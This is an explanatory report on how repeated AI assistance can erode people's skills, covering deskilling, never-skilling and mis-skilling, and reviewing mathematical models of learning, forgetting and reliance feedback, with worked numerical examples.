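# Long-run skill erosion from repeated AI assistance

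## What skill erosion is and why short-term gains can hide it

Skill erosion is the weakening of a person's ability to do a task unaided because a tool does so much of it that they lose practice. Psychologists were raising this worry about automated factories by the early 1980s. General-purpose AI systems extend it to more work because they can take over part of almost any desk job. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, point out that people become good at a job by doing the parts that AI takes over, such as framing a problem and exercising judgment.

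Suppose an analyst wrote ten company reports a week by herself for years. Now she gives five of them to an AI system and writes the other five, and the reports as a set are better than they used to be. Her output with AI is the ten reports that her manager reads. Her output without AI is what she would produce this week if the system went down. Her no-AI baseline is what she would produce unaided this week if she had never used AI.

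When a worker writes reports with AI, her manager sees the assisted reports but can't see what she would produce unaided unless someone takes the AI away. Skill erosion is the gap between that unaided output and a baseline, which is what she would now produce unaided if she had never used AI. Nobody can observe the baseline directly, so researchers have to estimate it from similar people who worked without AI. A productivity study usually measures the gap between assisted output and the baseline, so a large gain is compatible with any amount of erosion, including none.

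Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, express the same distinction in the notation of clinical trials. They compare the result of today's decision for a doctor who has had an algorithm's help on every case including this one, one who had it on every case until today, and one who never had it. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's decisions change with repeated use. The others can show whether help improved decisions, but they provide little evidence of what the doctors could still do alone.

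Good assisted work does not show that the person is learning. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, draws on research in which the conditions that make learning take effort also help people remember what they learned and use it in new situations. AI help can remove that effort. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, describes people in this position as "borrowing skills from the AI" in Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's speed with AI overstated what they later managed alone. However, they chose whether to ask for help, so the AI may not have caused the shortfall.

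### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Writing about medical education, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, define deskilling as the loss of skills a person already had, never-skilling as the failure to develop essential ones, and mis-skilling as the reinforcement of wrong behaviour by the AI's errors or biases. In the analyst's office, a veteran who can no longer build a cash-flow forecast from scratch has deskilled. A recruit who has only ever asked the AI for forecasts may never learn to build one. If the AI keeps counting one-off sales as regular income, another recruit may learn to make the same mistake in her own work.

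Only someone who once had a skill can lose it, so evidence of deskilling has to come from experts, preferably those whose earlier unaided performance is on record. Lenharo describes a Polish study of experienced colonoscopists that had such a record. These experts can't provide evidence of never-skilling, because they learned their trade before AI arrived. To study that, researchers need to compare novices who train with AI to novices who train without it, since novices have no earlier skilled performance to measure against. One trial has made this comparison in school mathematics.

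The failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, consider deskilling the most visible, because scores drop on tests that the person used to pass. Never-skilling causes no such drop, because the skill never formed. Mis-skilling looks like learning, and it may be the hardest to repair, because people have to suppress the wrong idea before they can learn the right one. In August 2026, Tsim and colleagues knew of direct clinical evidence for deskilling and of a randomised trial showing mis-skilling, but of no direct evidence for never-skilling among trainee doctors. Because never-skilling is so hard to see, the lack of direct evidence is only weak reassurance.

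AI assistance could plausibly keep people from developing skills in any trade they learn through apprenticeship. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) calls this "upskilling inhibition". It describes trainees who build judgment by working through difficult cases under supervision, and who miss that work when an AI consistently supplies the answer. Whether this does harm depends on whether they will ever need the skill. Tsim and colleagues give the example of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard. Nobody taught these surgeons to operate without it, and on this account they do not need to know how.

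### Practice, disuse and offloading

Learning by doing means acquiring a skill by performing the task and seeing the result, which teaches much more than instruction alone. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that operators of industrial plants develop working knowledge only through use and feedback. Operators taught theory in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it.

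People can also lose a skill they already have by not using it. An experienced operator who has to move a process to a new level makes a few well-judged adjustments and it settles quickly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator can become like an inexperienced one after a long period of only watching the machine. Timing and the sense of how hard to push fade early. Knowledge fades too, because how easily people recall something depends on how often they use it. Her example is any subject the reader passed an exam in at school and has ignored since.

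Cognitive offloading means using an outside tool to reduce mental load. *Brainrot* (2026) takes this definition from the psychologists Risko and Gilbert and gives the example of calculators, which adults who already know arithmetic can use for sums with little or no loss of skill. Abdulnour and colleagues see a benefit when offloading rote work frees a trainee's attention for harder tasks. Offloading becomes a problem when people hand over the work that was giving them practice. Greengrass describes a further step, in which a doctor also hands over the checking and no longer judges for herself whether the AI's answer is sound or fits the patient.

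### The simplest law of learning and forgetting

Caosun and Aral put learning and forgetting into a single equation. Write S for the analyst's independent skill, meaning how well she works without AI, and p for her reliance, the share of her work that she hands to it. Then

dS/dt = l[(1−p)(S̄−S) − pS]

The left side is how fast her skill changes. S̄ is her potential, the level she would reach if she did all the work herself for long enough, and l is the learning rate, which sets the pace of both learning and forgetting. The term (1−p)(S̄−S) is learning by doing, which grows with the share of work she does herself and shrinks as she nears her potential. The term pS is forgetting, which is faster when she has more skill.

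Multiplying out the learning term gives (1−p)S̄ − (1−p)S. Taking away pS then leaves (1−p)S̄ − S, because (1−p)S and pS add up to S. So the law is the same as

dS/dt = l[(1−p)S̄ − S]

and skill stops changing when the bracket is zero, at S = S̄(1−p). This is the steady state. With p = 0.5 the analyst ends at half her potential, and with p = 0.2 she keeps 80% of it. Her starting point makes no difference to where she ends: a veteran sinks to that level and a beginner climbs to it and stops. The learning rate decides only how long this takes, with the remaining distance halving every 0.69/l units of time.

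Caosun and Aral draw their illustrative curves with l = 0.3. They give that number no unit and did not estimate it from data. The table below shows the effect of half reliance if it were a yearly rate. The veteran starts at a potential of 100 and the beginners at zero. The AI's skill, A, is 160 on the same scale, and output with AI is the simple average of the veteran's half and the AI's half.

| Years | Veteran, unaided | Veteran, with AI | Beginner at half reliance, unaided | Beginner who never uses AI |
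|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 87 | 124 | 13 | 26 |
| 2 | 77 | 119 | 23 | 45 |
| 5 | 61 | 111 | 39 | 78 |
| 10 | 52 | 106 | 48 | 95 |

The veteran loses almost half of what she could do alone, yet her output with AI never drops below her old 100. Her output does decline, and a careful manager might notice, but because she does only half the work, each point of lost skill lowers it by only half a point. At 90% reliance, each point would lower it by a tenth of a point. If the AI improved by 13 points, or about 8%, over the first year, the figures would show no decline. The beginner's loss is even harder to detect. Her unaided skill rises every year, so tests of her alone would show steady progress, and only the last column shows that she has half the skill she would otherwise have had.

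In Caosun and Aral's model, adopting AI raises output at first in both the harmful and the good cases, so a manager cannot use early output to distinguish them. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends this point from single workers to whole cohorts and finds that the wage bill is no better a guide, because it falls whether or not the firm is still bringing on people who can replace its experts.

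The result that half reliance leaves half the potential holds only if people learn and forget at the same rate. If forgetting runs Δ times as fast as learning, the steady state becomes S̄(1−p)/(1−p+Δp), the form Huang and Vishnoi (2026) use in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. Half reliance then leaves a third of the potential when forgetting is twice as fast as learning, and two thirds when it is half as fast. Caosun and Aral report that unequal rates don't change their qualitative conclusions, but anyone making a forecast for a real office would have to measure both rates.

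The law also overstates the loss for someone who hands over everything to the AI. It predicts that their skill will fall to zero, but a veteran analyst surely keeps some. Huang and Vishnoi allow for this in their general model by letting unused skill drift towards a default level, which need not be zero. The law also leaves out what the analyst learns by reading the AI's reports, which could be a good deal for a beginner.

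### Bainbridge's irony

In the table, the AI is always available when the veteran wants it. Bainbridge was concerned with the person who has to take over when the machine fails. The designers she describes regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, leaving the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate and the duty of stepping in when something goes wrong. Her irony of automation is that the better the machine, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. An operator whose skills have declined from disuse then needs more skill than average, because something is already wrong with the plant and the usual actions may not work.

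Watching the machine does not make up for lost practice. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could effectively monitor a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it, so operators may not notice the trend until it is beyond control. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. She also wrote that the first automated plants, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. She argues from control-room experience and does not measure how fast skill fades, so her paper gives more support for the logic of the irony than for any estimate of its size.

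*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this irony mathematically for a worker who is less skilled than the AI. The model treats AI reliability, meaning how often the system works as intended, separately from the quality of its output. The worker loses skill when the firm leaves the task to a working AI, and gains skill by staying engaged, partly because she has to do the job herself when the AI fails. Her skill holds steady when the gain equals the loss. If the model's learning and erosion rates are equal, this requires about 67% engagement when the AI fails half the time, 91% when it fails one time in ten, and 99% when it fails one time in a hundred. An employer would find it hard to justify near-total engagement with a system that almost always works, which is the same difficulty Bainbridge described.

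### Why reliance does not stay fixed

The steady state S̄(1−p) assumes that p is constant, so the analyst hands over five reports every week, however her skill or the AI changes. Huang and Vishnoi observe that mathematical models of learning and forgetting typically take the amount of practice as given, whereas people adjust their reliance to the results they see. The analyst will probably hand over a sixth report if the AI's keep coming out better than her own, and she will take some back if hers are better. Her skill then depends on her reliance, and her reliance depends on how her skill compares with the AI's, so modeling both requires an equation for p as well as the one for S.

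## When people rely on AI more each time it outperforms them

Huang and Vishnoi model a person who meets the same kind of task over and over, and who each time either does it herself or hands it to an AI system. Someone scores the result. When she did the work, her skill goes up a little, and when the AI did it, her skill slips. She also compares her own score with the AI's and shifts her reliance towards whichever is better. If the steps are small and there are many of them, her average path follows two equations:

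dS/dt = S(1−S)[(1−p)(1−S) − ΔpS]

dp/dt = kp(1−p)[(1−S)² − (1−A)²]

As before, S is her independent skill and p is her reliance. Skill now runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is full mastery of the task, and A is the AI's skill on the same scale.

### What the terms mean

The square bracket in the first equation repeats the simple law of learning and forgetting, with her potential set to 1. The first term is learning and the second is forgetting, which runs Δ times as fast. The factor S(1−S) in front affects how fast her skill changes, but not whether it rises or falls. It is small at both ends of the scale, so a beginner improves slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near mastery.

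In the second equation, 1−S is how far her own work falls short of perfect. The model squares this gap, so one large error counts for more than two errors half its size. The AI's squared error is (1−A)². The bracket is positive when her squared error is larger than the AI's, so she relies on the AI more in that case and less when hers is smaller. The number k sets how quickly she adjusts. The factor p(1−p) makes reliance change slowly when it is close to 0 or 1. Because this factor is zero when p is 0, someone who has never used AI never starts, so the model applies to people who have already begun.

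### How one steady state becomes two outcomes

Suppose first that an employer fixes the trainee's reliance. As under the simple law, her skill then has a single steady state:

S = (1−p)/(1−p+Δp)

With Δ = 2 and p = 0.3, this is 0.54. Improving the AI system does not change this figure, because nothing in the first equation depends on A.

Once she is free to adjust, reliance comes to rest only when it reaches 0 or 1, or when her skill exactly equals the AI's. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this leaves two stable outcomes. In one she has full skill and uses no AI. In the other she hands over everything and has no skill left. They also find a fifth resting point between the corners of the map, at

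S = A, p = (1−A)/(1−A+ΔA)

This point is a saddle, named after the shape of a mountain pass, where a ball can balance but the slightest push sends it down into one valley or the other. The few paths that lead into the saddle form a curve across the map of possible starting points, and this curve is the tipping line. People who start above it, with more reliance than the line marks for their skill level, end up dependent, while those who start below it end up skilled. Huang and Vishnoi also rule out endless cycles of skill and reliance, so everyone reaches one of these two outcomes except a person who starts exactly on the line.

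The dependent person loses all skill because the default level of unused skill is set to zero. If the default is D instead, that person's skill ends at D. The saddle's reliance then becomes (1−A)/(1−A+Δ(A−D)), if the AI is better than D. For A = 0.5 and Δ = 2, a default of 0.2 raises it from 0.33 to 0.45. People who keep some of what they learned can therefore rely on AI more before they tip into dependence, but there is still a threshold.

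### Two trainees on either side of the line

For an AI at A = 0.5, with k = 3 and Δ = 2, the saddle is at a skill of 0.5 and a reliance of 0.33. Ruth and Tom both start at a skill of 0.4, so the AI is a bit better than either of them. Ruth gives it 30% of her work and Tom gives it 20%. At their skill, the tipping line is at a reliance of about 0.24, so Ruth starts just above it and Tom just below.

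Huang and Vishnoi use these settings, and Ruth's starting point, as the defaults in their plots. The value of 0.24 and the figures in the following table were calculated for this report by solving their equations numerically. The model doesn't specify how long a unit of time is, so it could be a month or several years.

| Time | Ruth, unaided skill | Ruth, reliance | Tom, unaided skill | Tom, reliance | Trainee who never uses AI, skill |
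|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

As long as the AI is better than the trainees, they rely on it more and more, and this slows their learning. Tom reaches the AI's level after about two units of time, when he is giving it a quarter of his work. From then on he does better alone, so he takes work back and learns faster. Ruth never reaches the AI's level. Her skill improves to about 0.43, but by then she is handing over so much work that she starts to forget faster than she learns.

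If an employer had fixed Ruth's reliance at 0.3, she would have improved to 0.54 and overtaken the AI. She does worse because she is free to change her reliance in response to the scores, even though each change is sensible on the day she makes it.

As with the beginner at half reliance, an early test would miss Ruth's loss of skill, because her unaided skill at time 2 is higher than when she started. Her work with AI also shows little sign of the loss, since her average squared error stays between 0.25 and 0.33 throughout. The AI's advantage over her also seems to grow, although the AI has not changed. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) gives a small example in which assisted performance falls from 90 to 85 and unaided performance falls from 80 to 70, so the apparent benefit of assistance rises from 10 points to 15.

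### Why novices are the most exposed

A novice is further behind the AI than an experienced worker is, so her reliance rises faster and her skill must improve more before her reliance can start to fall. Huang and Vishnoi report that, with the settings above, a learner with a skill of 0.2 does not recover if her initial reliance is above 0.07. She could start by handing over one task in twenty and recover, but not one in ten.

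The proof that the line never slopes downwards compares two learners. If one starts with less skill, or more reliance, or both, she will never later have more skill than the other or rely on the AI less. So if a given amount of reliance is enough to tip someone, it also tips everyone who is less skilled. The line runs from the corner where skill and reliance are both 0 to the corner where both are 1.

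Experts are not entirely safe, because the line reaches maximum reliance only at full mastery. An expert with a skill of 0.8 is far better than an AI at 0.5, and will start taking work back as soon as she compares the two. But if an employer has moved her to a reliance of 0.7, which is above the line at that skill, she loses skill faster than she takes back the work. By the time her reliance has fallen a little, she has become worse than the AI, and her reliance starts to rise again.

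Faster forgetting lowers the line for everybody. In the example, the saddle's reliance is 0.5 if people forget as fast as they learn, 0.33 if they forget twice as fast and 0.2 if four times as fast. A faster response to the scores leaves the saddle where it is but tilts the line around it. This puts people who are worse than the AI at greater risk, because they turn to it sooner, and makes people who are better than it safer.

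Nobody has measured Δ for work with AI. The nearest evidence is on ordinary disuse. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a decay curve to a meta-analysis of 53 studies of unused skills. He estimates that it takes about 48 days for cognitive skills to lose half of what they will eventually lose, and about 106 days for physical skills. Δ is therefore plausibly higher for desk work than for manual work. But the half-lives can't be used directly in Huang and Vishnoi's equations, because they come from people who had stopped practising altogether, and because Δ also depends on how fast the same people learn.

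### Why a better AI tips more people

Huang and Vishnoi prove that the tipping line falls as the AI improves. They also prove that for any learner who starts short of full mastery and relies on the AI at all, some level of AI skill would tip them. The table gives the highest safe reliance for AI skill levels of 0.5 and 0.6. The saddle values follow from the formula, and the 0.07 is from Huang and Vishnoi. The other values are new calculations.

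| Unaided skill at the start | Tipping line when A = 0.5 | Tipping line when A = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Tom started at a skill of 0.4 and a reliance of 0.2. With the better AI, he is well above the line and ends up dependent like Ruth. His skill has to reach 0.6 before his reliance stops growing, but his reliance gets too high for him to reach that level.

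Tom would tip in the same way if the AI's skill stayed at 0.5 but he believed it was 0.6. In the version of the model where people misjudge the AI, their reliance depends on the skill they believe it has, while practice affects their own skill as before. Tom's path is therefore the same in both cases, but his final output is worse when the AI's skill is really 0.5, so a fluent system that people overrate could do more harm than a plainly weak one.

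### Why the early gains have to end

At the start, Ruth's output with AI is better than her output without it, since the AI is better than she is. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this advantage always runs out. Write B for the skill that the same learner would have had by now if she had never used AI. The assisted learner's average squared error minus the unaided learner's is then

(1−p)[(1−S)² − (1−B)²] + p[(1−A)² − (1−B)²]

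A negative total means that AI is still helping. The first part covers the work the assisted learner keeps. It is never negative, because she has had less practice, so S never exceeds B. The second part covers the work she hands over, and it is negative only while B is below A. But the unaided learner's skill follows dB/dt = B(1−B)², so it keeps rising towards full mastery and eventually passes the AI's. From then on, both parts count against the assisted learner.

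The time she needs to pass the AI comes from integrating that equation. It is the increase in ln(B/(1−B)) + 1/(1−B) between her starting skill and the AI's. From 0.4 to 0.5 it works out at 0.74 units of time. This is only the latest date at which the gains can end. For Ruth they end much sooner, after about 0.26 units, because she is already falling behind on the work she keeps. (Both figures are fresh calculations.)

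The theorem applies to Tom too. After his early gains end, his output stays below what it would have been without AI. But he and the trainee who never used AI both approach full mastery, so the gap between them shrinks towards zero, while Ruth's gap is permanent. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that AI assistance always does lasting damage.

With a better AI, the gains last longer. In Huang and Vishnoi's worked example, the time at which the gains end jumps from about 1.5 units to almost 4 once the AI's skill reaches around 0.78. The assisted learner still falls behind, but by then she is passing nearly everything to a good AI, so she catches up for a while before losing the lead for good. A school that judged the tool by grades over a single course might see only the gains.

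### What happens if the AI is better than any human could become

The proof works only if the unaided learner eventually overtakes the AI. Huang and Vishnoi guarantee this by choosing a scale on which practice brings people to a skill of 1 and the AI is always below 1. This assumption may be reasonable for long division or a standard cash-flow forecast, but it is doubtful for tasks in which the best people level off well short of perfection and the AI does not.

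If the learner's skill has a ceiling H below the AI's skill A, the term (1−p)(1−S) in the first equation becomes (1−p)(H−S). A learner who starts below A can then never reach it, so the AI always outperforms her and her reliance always rises. The tipping line disappears, and dependence is the only stable outcome. Tom would lose his skill however little he relied on the AI at first.

But once he hands over all the work, his output equals the AI's, which is better than anything he could have produced after a lifetime of practice. His output may dip before then if his skill falls faster than he hands over the work, but it need not stay below the no-AI baseline. The veteran analyst under Caosun and Aral's law was in this position, which is why her assisted output never dropped below its old level.

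Krakauer's independently developed model has a similar feature, but its ceiling is the share of a tool's workings that a user can reconstruct in her head. If this ceiling is below the skill level at which people feel tempted to use the tool, everyone in the model ends up dependent, however skilled they were at the start.

The conclusion about output also weakens gradually as the AI approaches the ceiling, even in the original model. A fully dependent learner's error is (1−A)², which is 0.25 for an AI at 0.5 and 0.01 for an AI at 0.9. Starting from 0.4, the unaided learner would need about 11 units of time to pass an AI at 0.9, and about 103 to pass one at 0.99. So in this model, as AI gets better, loss of skill becomes more certain, but the resulting loss of output becomes smaller and comes later. Using the model to argue that better AI will make the workforce less productive gets the direction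 wrong, at least on days when the AI works. The model leaves out the output lost on days when the AI fails, because the learner never has to step in for a broken system.

### How far the result depends on these equations

Huang and Vishnoi tried eight changes to the model. For each change, they report two stable outcomes with a boundary between them, but the support ranges from an exact proof to a set of simulations.

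| Change to the model | Effect | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI brilliant on some tasks and poor on others | Same equations, with a lower effective A | Proved |
| Learner misjudges the AI's skill | Reliance turns at the skill she believes the AI has | Proved |
| Errors count by a power other than the square | Saddle moves, boundary changes shape | Saddle derived, boundary simulated |
| Learner picks up skill from AI output | Dependent learner keeps some skill | Final skill derived, boundary simulated |
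| AI improves over time | Boundary moves down while people are learning | Approximate analysis and simulation |
| AI output depends partly on the user's skill | Weak novices gain some protection, experts may lose some | Saddle derived, boundary simulated |
| Random noise in how reliance adjusts | Boundary becomes a narrow band of uncertain outcomes | Simulated |
| Two skills that fade at different rates | Boundary becomes a surface | Mostly simulated |

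Because the model squares an AI's errors, occasional failures greatly lower its effective skill. An AI that is perfect nine times out of ten and useless the tenth time has an average skill of 0.9, but people in the model respond to it as if its skill were a steady 0.68. An unreliable AI is therefore safer for its users' skills than a consistent one with the same average, provided that they notice the failures.

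The most obvious omission from the basic model is learning from the AI's output, which might matter a great deal for a beginner. Huang and Vishnoi add it with a number β, which measures how strongly reading the AI's work pulls the learner towards the AI's level. If she relies on the AI fully, her skill settles at βA/(β+Δ) instead of zero, where A is the AI's skill and Δ is the rate of forgetting. When β equals Δ, this is half the AI's skill. The saddle stays in the same place, and as long as she forgets at all, dependence remains a stable outcome, with her skill below the AI's. The pull also lowers the skill of experts who are better than the AI, because copying its work moves them towards its level.

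This last feature is open to question, since a good editor can read weak drafts all day without writing worse herself. *Managing the Human Fallback* instead holds a worker's skill constant once she is at or above the AI's level, so only workers below that level learn from its output. Which rule is more accurate probably depends on whether people study the AI's output or just accept it, and neither paper estimates that from data.

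All the variants also assume that people either do a task or hand it over, but many people now ask for a draft, check it, correct it and ask again. Heydari notes that delegating a task can give people less practice at doing it while letting them become better at supervising it. A model with one skill and one measure of reliance cannot represent an analyst who gets worse at building forecasts and better at catching mistakes in them. The two-skill variant cannot either, because both of its skills fade when the AI does the work.

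Other models with different assumptions give similar results, which is some reassurance that the tipping line does not depend on one set of formulas. In Krakauer's model, people use a tool more when it is more available and when their competence has dropped below a threshold, without comparing scores. He finds two stable states only within a range of availability. With his chosen settings, an untrained user loses competence once availability passes about 0.38 of its maximum, while a well-trained user keeps it until about 0.87, so novices are also the most exposed in his model. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses another pair of linked equations, in which dependence reinforces itself past a critical point. However, *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds two outcomes in a population only if the feedback from skill loss is stronger than the forces opposing it.

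### Whether people adjust their reliance in this way

One experiment bears directly on the second equation's claim about behaviour. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people each worked through 30 tasks with a simulated AI. The tasks covered grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and the AI's accuracy was fixed for each type. On every task, people saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right and then estimated how accurate the AI would be in future.

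People relied on the AI more when they believed it was more accurate, as the model requires, but their beliefs moved only about half as far as the evidence justified. They also carried beliefs from one kind of task to the next. An extra 10 points of confidence in the AI at the end of one task was associated with an extra 3 or 4 points at the start of another. Huang and Vishnoi treat each kind of task separately. If trust carries over, an AI that is excellent at grammar could lead people to rely on it for work at which it is no better than they are.

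Ruth stays above the tipping line even if people learn about the AI more slowly. As a rough translation of the experiment, suppose they adjust their reliance at half the speed in the example, so that k is 1.5 instead of 3. The tipping line at her level of skill then rises only from 0.24 to about 0.27 (again calculated for this report).

People's reliance depended mainly on their beliefs about the AI and less on their confidence in themselves, which is harder to reconcile with the model. The feedback loop works only if Ruth notices that she is getting worse and responds by handing over more work. If she judges only the AI, her reliance will stop rising once her opinion of it settles, and her skill will level off too, as it does under fixed reliance. However, confidence is not the same as skill, and Biswas and colleagues did not follow people for long enough to see their skill change, so their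 experiment does not test this half of the loop.

People may not adjust smoothly either. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed the same 7,200 trials and found that the stated belief did not change in 67.3% of them. When it did change, it moved almost as far as the evidence justified. Rounding could explain some of the unchanged answers, since people were choosing numbers on a scale from 0 to 100. If the pattern is real, though, reliance changes in occasional jumps, and a single jump could carry a person across the tipping line when the smooth equation predicts she would stay below it.

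There is even less evidence for the tipping line itself. Krakauer rates the support for two stable states in his model as "moderate; indirect". It comes from pilots who fly less by hand, lose confidence and then use the autopilot more. To test this, he proposes giving the same people more access to a tool and then less. If there are two states, taking away a little access should not be enough to bring their skill back.

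Huang and Vishnoi describe a test in which researchers would follow people over many similar tasks and record how much each person hands over to the AI. Everyone would do some randomly chosen tasks alone, because results from tasks people choose to keep are a misleading measure of their skill. Researchers could use the data to estimate A, k and Δ, plot the line and see whether people above it go on to lose skill. The model would lose support if early reliance made no difference to later skill among people who began equally skilled, or if a better AI did not lower the line. Huang and Vishnoi have so far run the calculation only on invented data.

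Even a successful test would not show whether Ruth has made a mistake. In these equations, she responds to today's scores and ignores what she will be able to do next year. Someone who foresaw the decline might take back some of the work before losing the skill, or might decide that the skill was no longer worth the effort of keeping.

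## When informed users and employers choose to let skill decline

Caosun and Aral model someone who does see the decline coming. Take the analyst again, and suppose she understands the simple law of learning and forgetting, so she knows how much skill any level of reliance will cost her and how soon. Her output is

(1−p)S + (α + βS − γp)p

The first part is the work she keeps, done at her own skill S. The second is the share p she hands over, and the bracket gives the value of each unit. The AI adds α regardless of who uses it, and βS in proportion to her skill, for instance because a good analyst asks for the right forecast and spots a wrong one. The γp term lowers this value because she hands over the most suitable work first and gains less from each further piece.

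At every moment she chooses how much to rely on AI to maximize her total output over time, with later output counting for less. At a discount rate δ of 0.1, output a year away counts for about 10% less than output today. Caosun and Aral treat this rate as a ten-year horizon and a rate of 0.33 as a three-year one.

### When a lasting loss is worth taking

The algebra is simplest when β = 1. Her output is then S + αp − γp², so an extra point of skill adds the same amount to her output however much work she hands over.

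Suppose she is at her potential, S̄, and hands over a tiny share ε of her work for good. The AI adds αε to her output from then on. Her skill eventually falls by S̄ε, but only gradually, and after t years she has lost S̄ε(1−e^(−lt)), where l is the learning rate. A steady flow of 1 a year is worth 1/δ today, and a flow that fades at rate l is worth 1/(δ+l). So the gain is worth αε/δ, and the loss is worth

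S̄ε[1/δ − 1/(δ+l)] = S̄ε · l/[δ(δ+l)]

The gain is larger if

α > lS̄/(δ+l)

This is the adoption threshold. Above it, she hands over more work until the gain from the next piece, α − 2γp, has fallen to the same threshold, which gives

p = [α − lS̄/(δ+l)]/(2γ)

Her skill settles at S̄(1−p), and her long-run output is S̄ + p(α − S̄ − γp). That is more than she produced before only if α − S̄ is larger than γp. Putting in the value of p turns this condition into

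α > (2δ+l)S̄/(δ+l)

This is the break-even point. If α lies between the adoption threshold and the break-even point, she adopts AI with full information and ends up producing less than if she had never used it. Caosun and Aral call this outcome steady-state loss.

With l = 0.3, δ = 0.1, and both S̄ and γ set to 1, the adoption threshold is 0.75 and the break-even point is 1.25. At α = 1, the worker hands over an eighth of her work to AI. Her output jumps from 1 to about 1.11, then falls as her skill declines to 0.875, and settles near 0.98. It stays above its old level for almost seven years. Her discounted lifetime output is 10.16, compared with 10 without AI. The seven-year figure and the two totals are new calculations from the model. By her own standards, several years of higher output were worth a permanent loss of under 2%.

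The trade can also be reversed. In the model, if she gives up AI, she regains half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years. This assumes that people relearn at the same rate as they forget, and that someone lets her practise.

The gap between the two thresholds is 2δS̄/(δ+l), so it depends on patience. For someone who cared as much about the distant future as about today, the gap would be zero, and they would never accept a lasting loss of skill. With a three-year horizon, the gap runs from 0.48 to 1.52. Faster learning narrows it, because the harm from lost skill then arrives sooner and weighs more in the decision.

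Caosun and Aral conclude that raising awareness of skill erosion does not prevent it. This follows for the person in their model, who is already fully informed and so learns nothing from a warning. Ruth compared only today's scores and might well change her behaviour if somebody told her how her skill would decline, so the conclusion is not a reason to avoid warning real workers.

### Five kinds of deployment

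When β can vary, Caosun and Aral divide deployments into five regions. They map these regions using weaker diminishing returns (γ = 0.15), which makes full automation more attractive. The following table shows where the worker ends up at one point in each region. The numbers are new calculations, and the jobs are Caosun and Aral's examples.

| Region | α | β | Long-run reliance | Long-run output (no AI = 1) | Example |
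|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI not worth using | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| Partial use, lasting loss | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafts |
| Full automation, lasting loss | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | Customer service scripting |
| Partial use, lasting gain | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 1.02 | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
| Full automation, lasting gain | 1.3 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | Data entry, templated letters |

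Under full automation, the worker's skill falls to zero and output settles at α − γ. If that exceeds S̄, the AI alone outperforms the worker at the highest skill they could have reached. The same happens in Huang and Vishnoi's model once the AI is above the human ceiling.

The two rows for partial use have the same α. In the good deployment, the worker hands over slightly more work and keeps less skill (0.45 against 0.50), but her remaining skill also improves the AI's work. To tell a good deployment from a bad one, an employer would therefore need to know how much the assisted work gains from the user's expertise, as well as how skilled the user is without the AI.

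Nobody can yet place a real office on this map. Caosun and Aral have no measure of α, and for β they use an occupational database's ratings of how much judgment a job needs. Among seven experiments with enough data, the ratings separated three in which AI mostly helped weaker workers from two in which it mostly helped stronger ones. This supports the distinction between α and β but doesn't test what happens to anyone's skill. Usage is a cruder sign. If experienced staff rely on the tool more than juniors do for the same task, it probably rewards expertise.

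A deployment can also move across the map. Better AI raises α, which moves work towards the last row. Users tend to check less as a tool becomes familiar, which lowers β. A hospital could move from the fourth row to the second without changing its software if its doctors stopped questioning the output.

### Why foresight can still produce experts and dependents

The value of β also determines who wants the AI most. When β is above 1, skilled workers gain more from it and use it more. If they lose skill, they cut back, which lets the skill recover, so people with the same potential end up at the same skill level.

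When β is below 1, the least skilled workers gain most from AI, so they rely on it, lose skill, and then rely on it more, as Ruth did. Skilled workers use little AI and keep improving. If β is only slightly below 1, forgetting and relearning still bring everyone's skill levels together eventually. With the settings in the table, people instead end up at one extreme or the other once β falls below about 0.825.

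With α = 0.95, β = 0.5 and a ten-year horizon, a worker with starting skill S who permanently hands all her work to AI produces 0.8 + 0.5S at first and 0.8 in the end, for a total value of 8 + 1.25S. If she practises without AI, her output climbs towards 1 and the total is 7.5 + 2.5S. The totals are equal at a starting skill of 0.4. Below that, handing everything over is better, above it, practising is better, and no mixture of the two improves on either choice. So a trainee at 0.3 gives up learning for good (8.375 against 8.25), while a colleague at 0.5 refuses the AI and becomes an expert (8.75 against 8.625).

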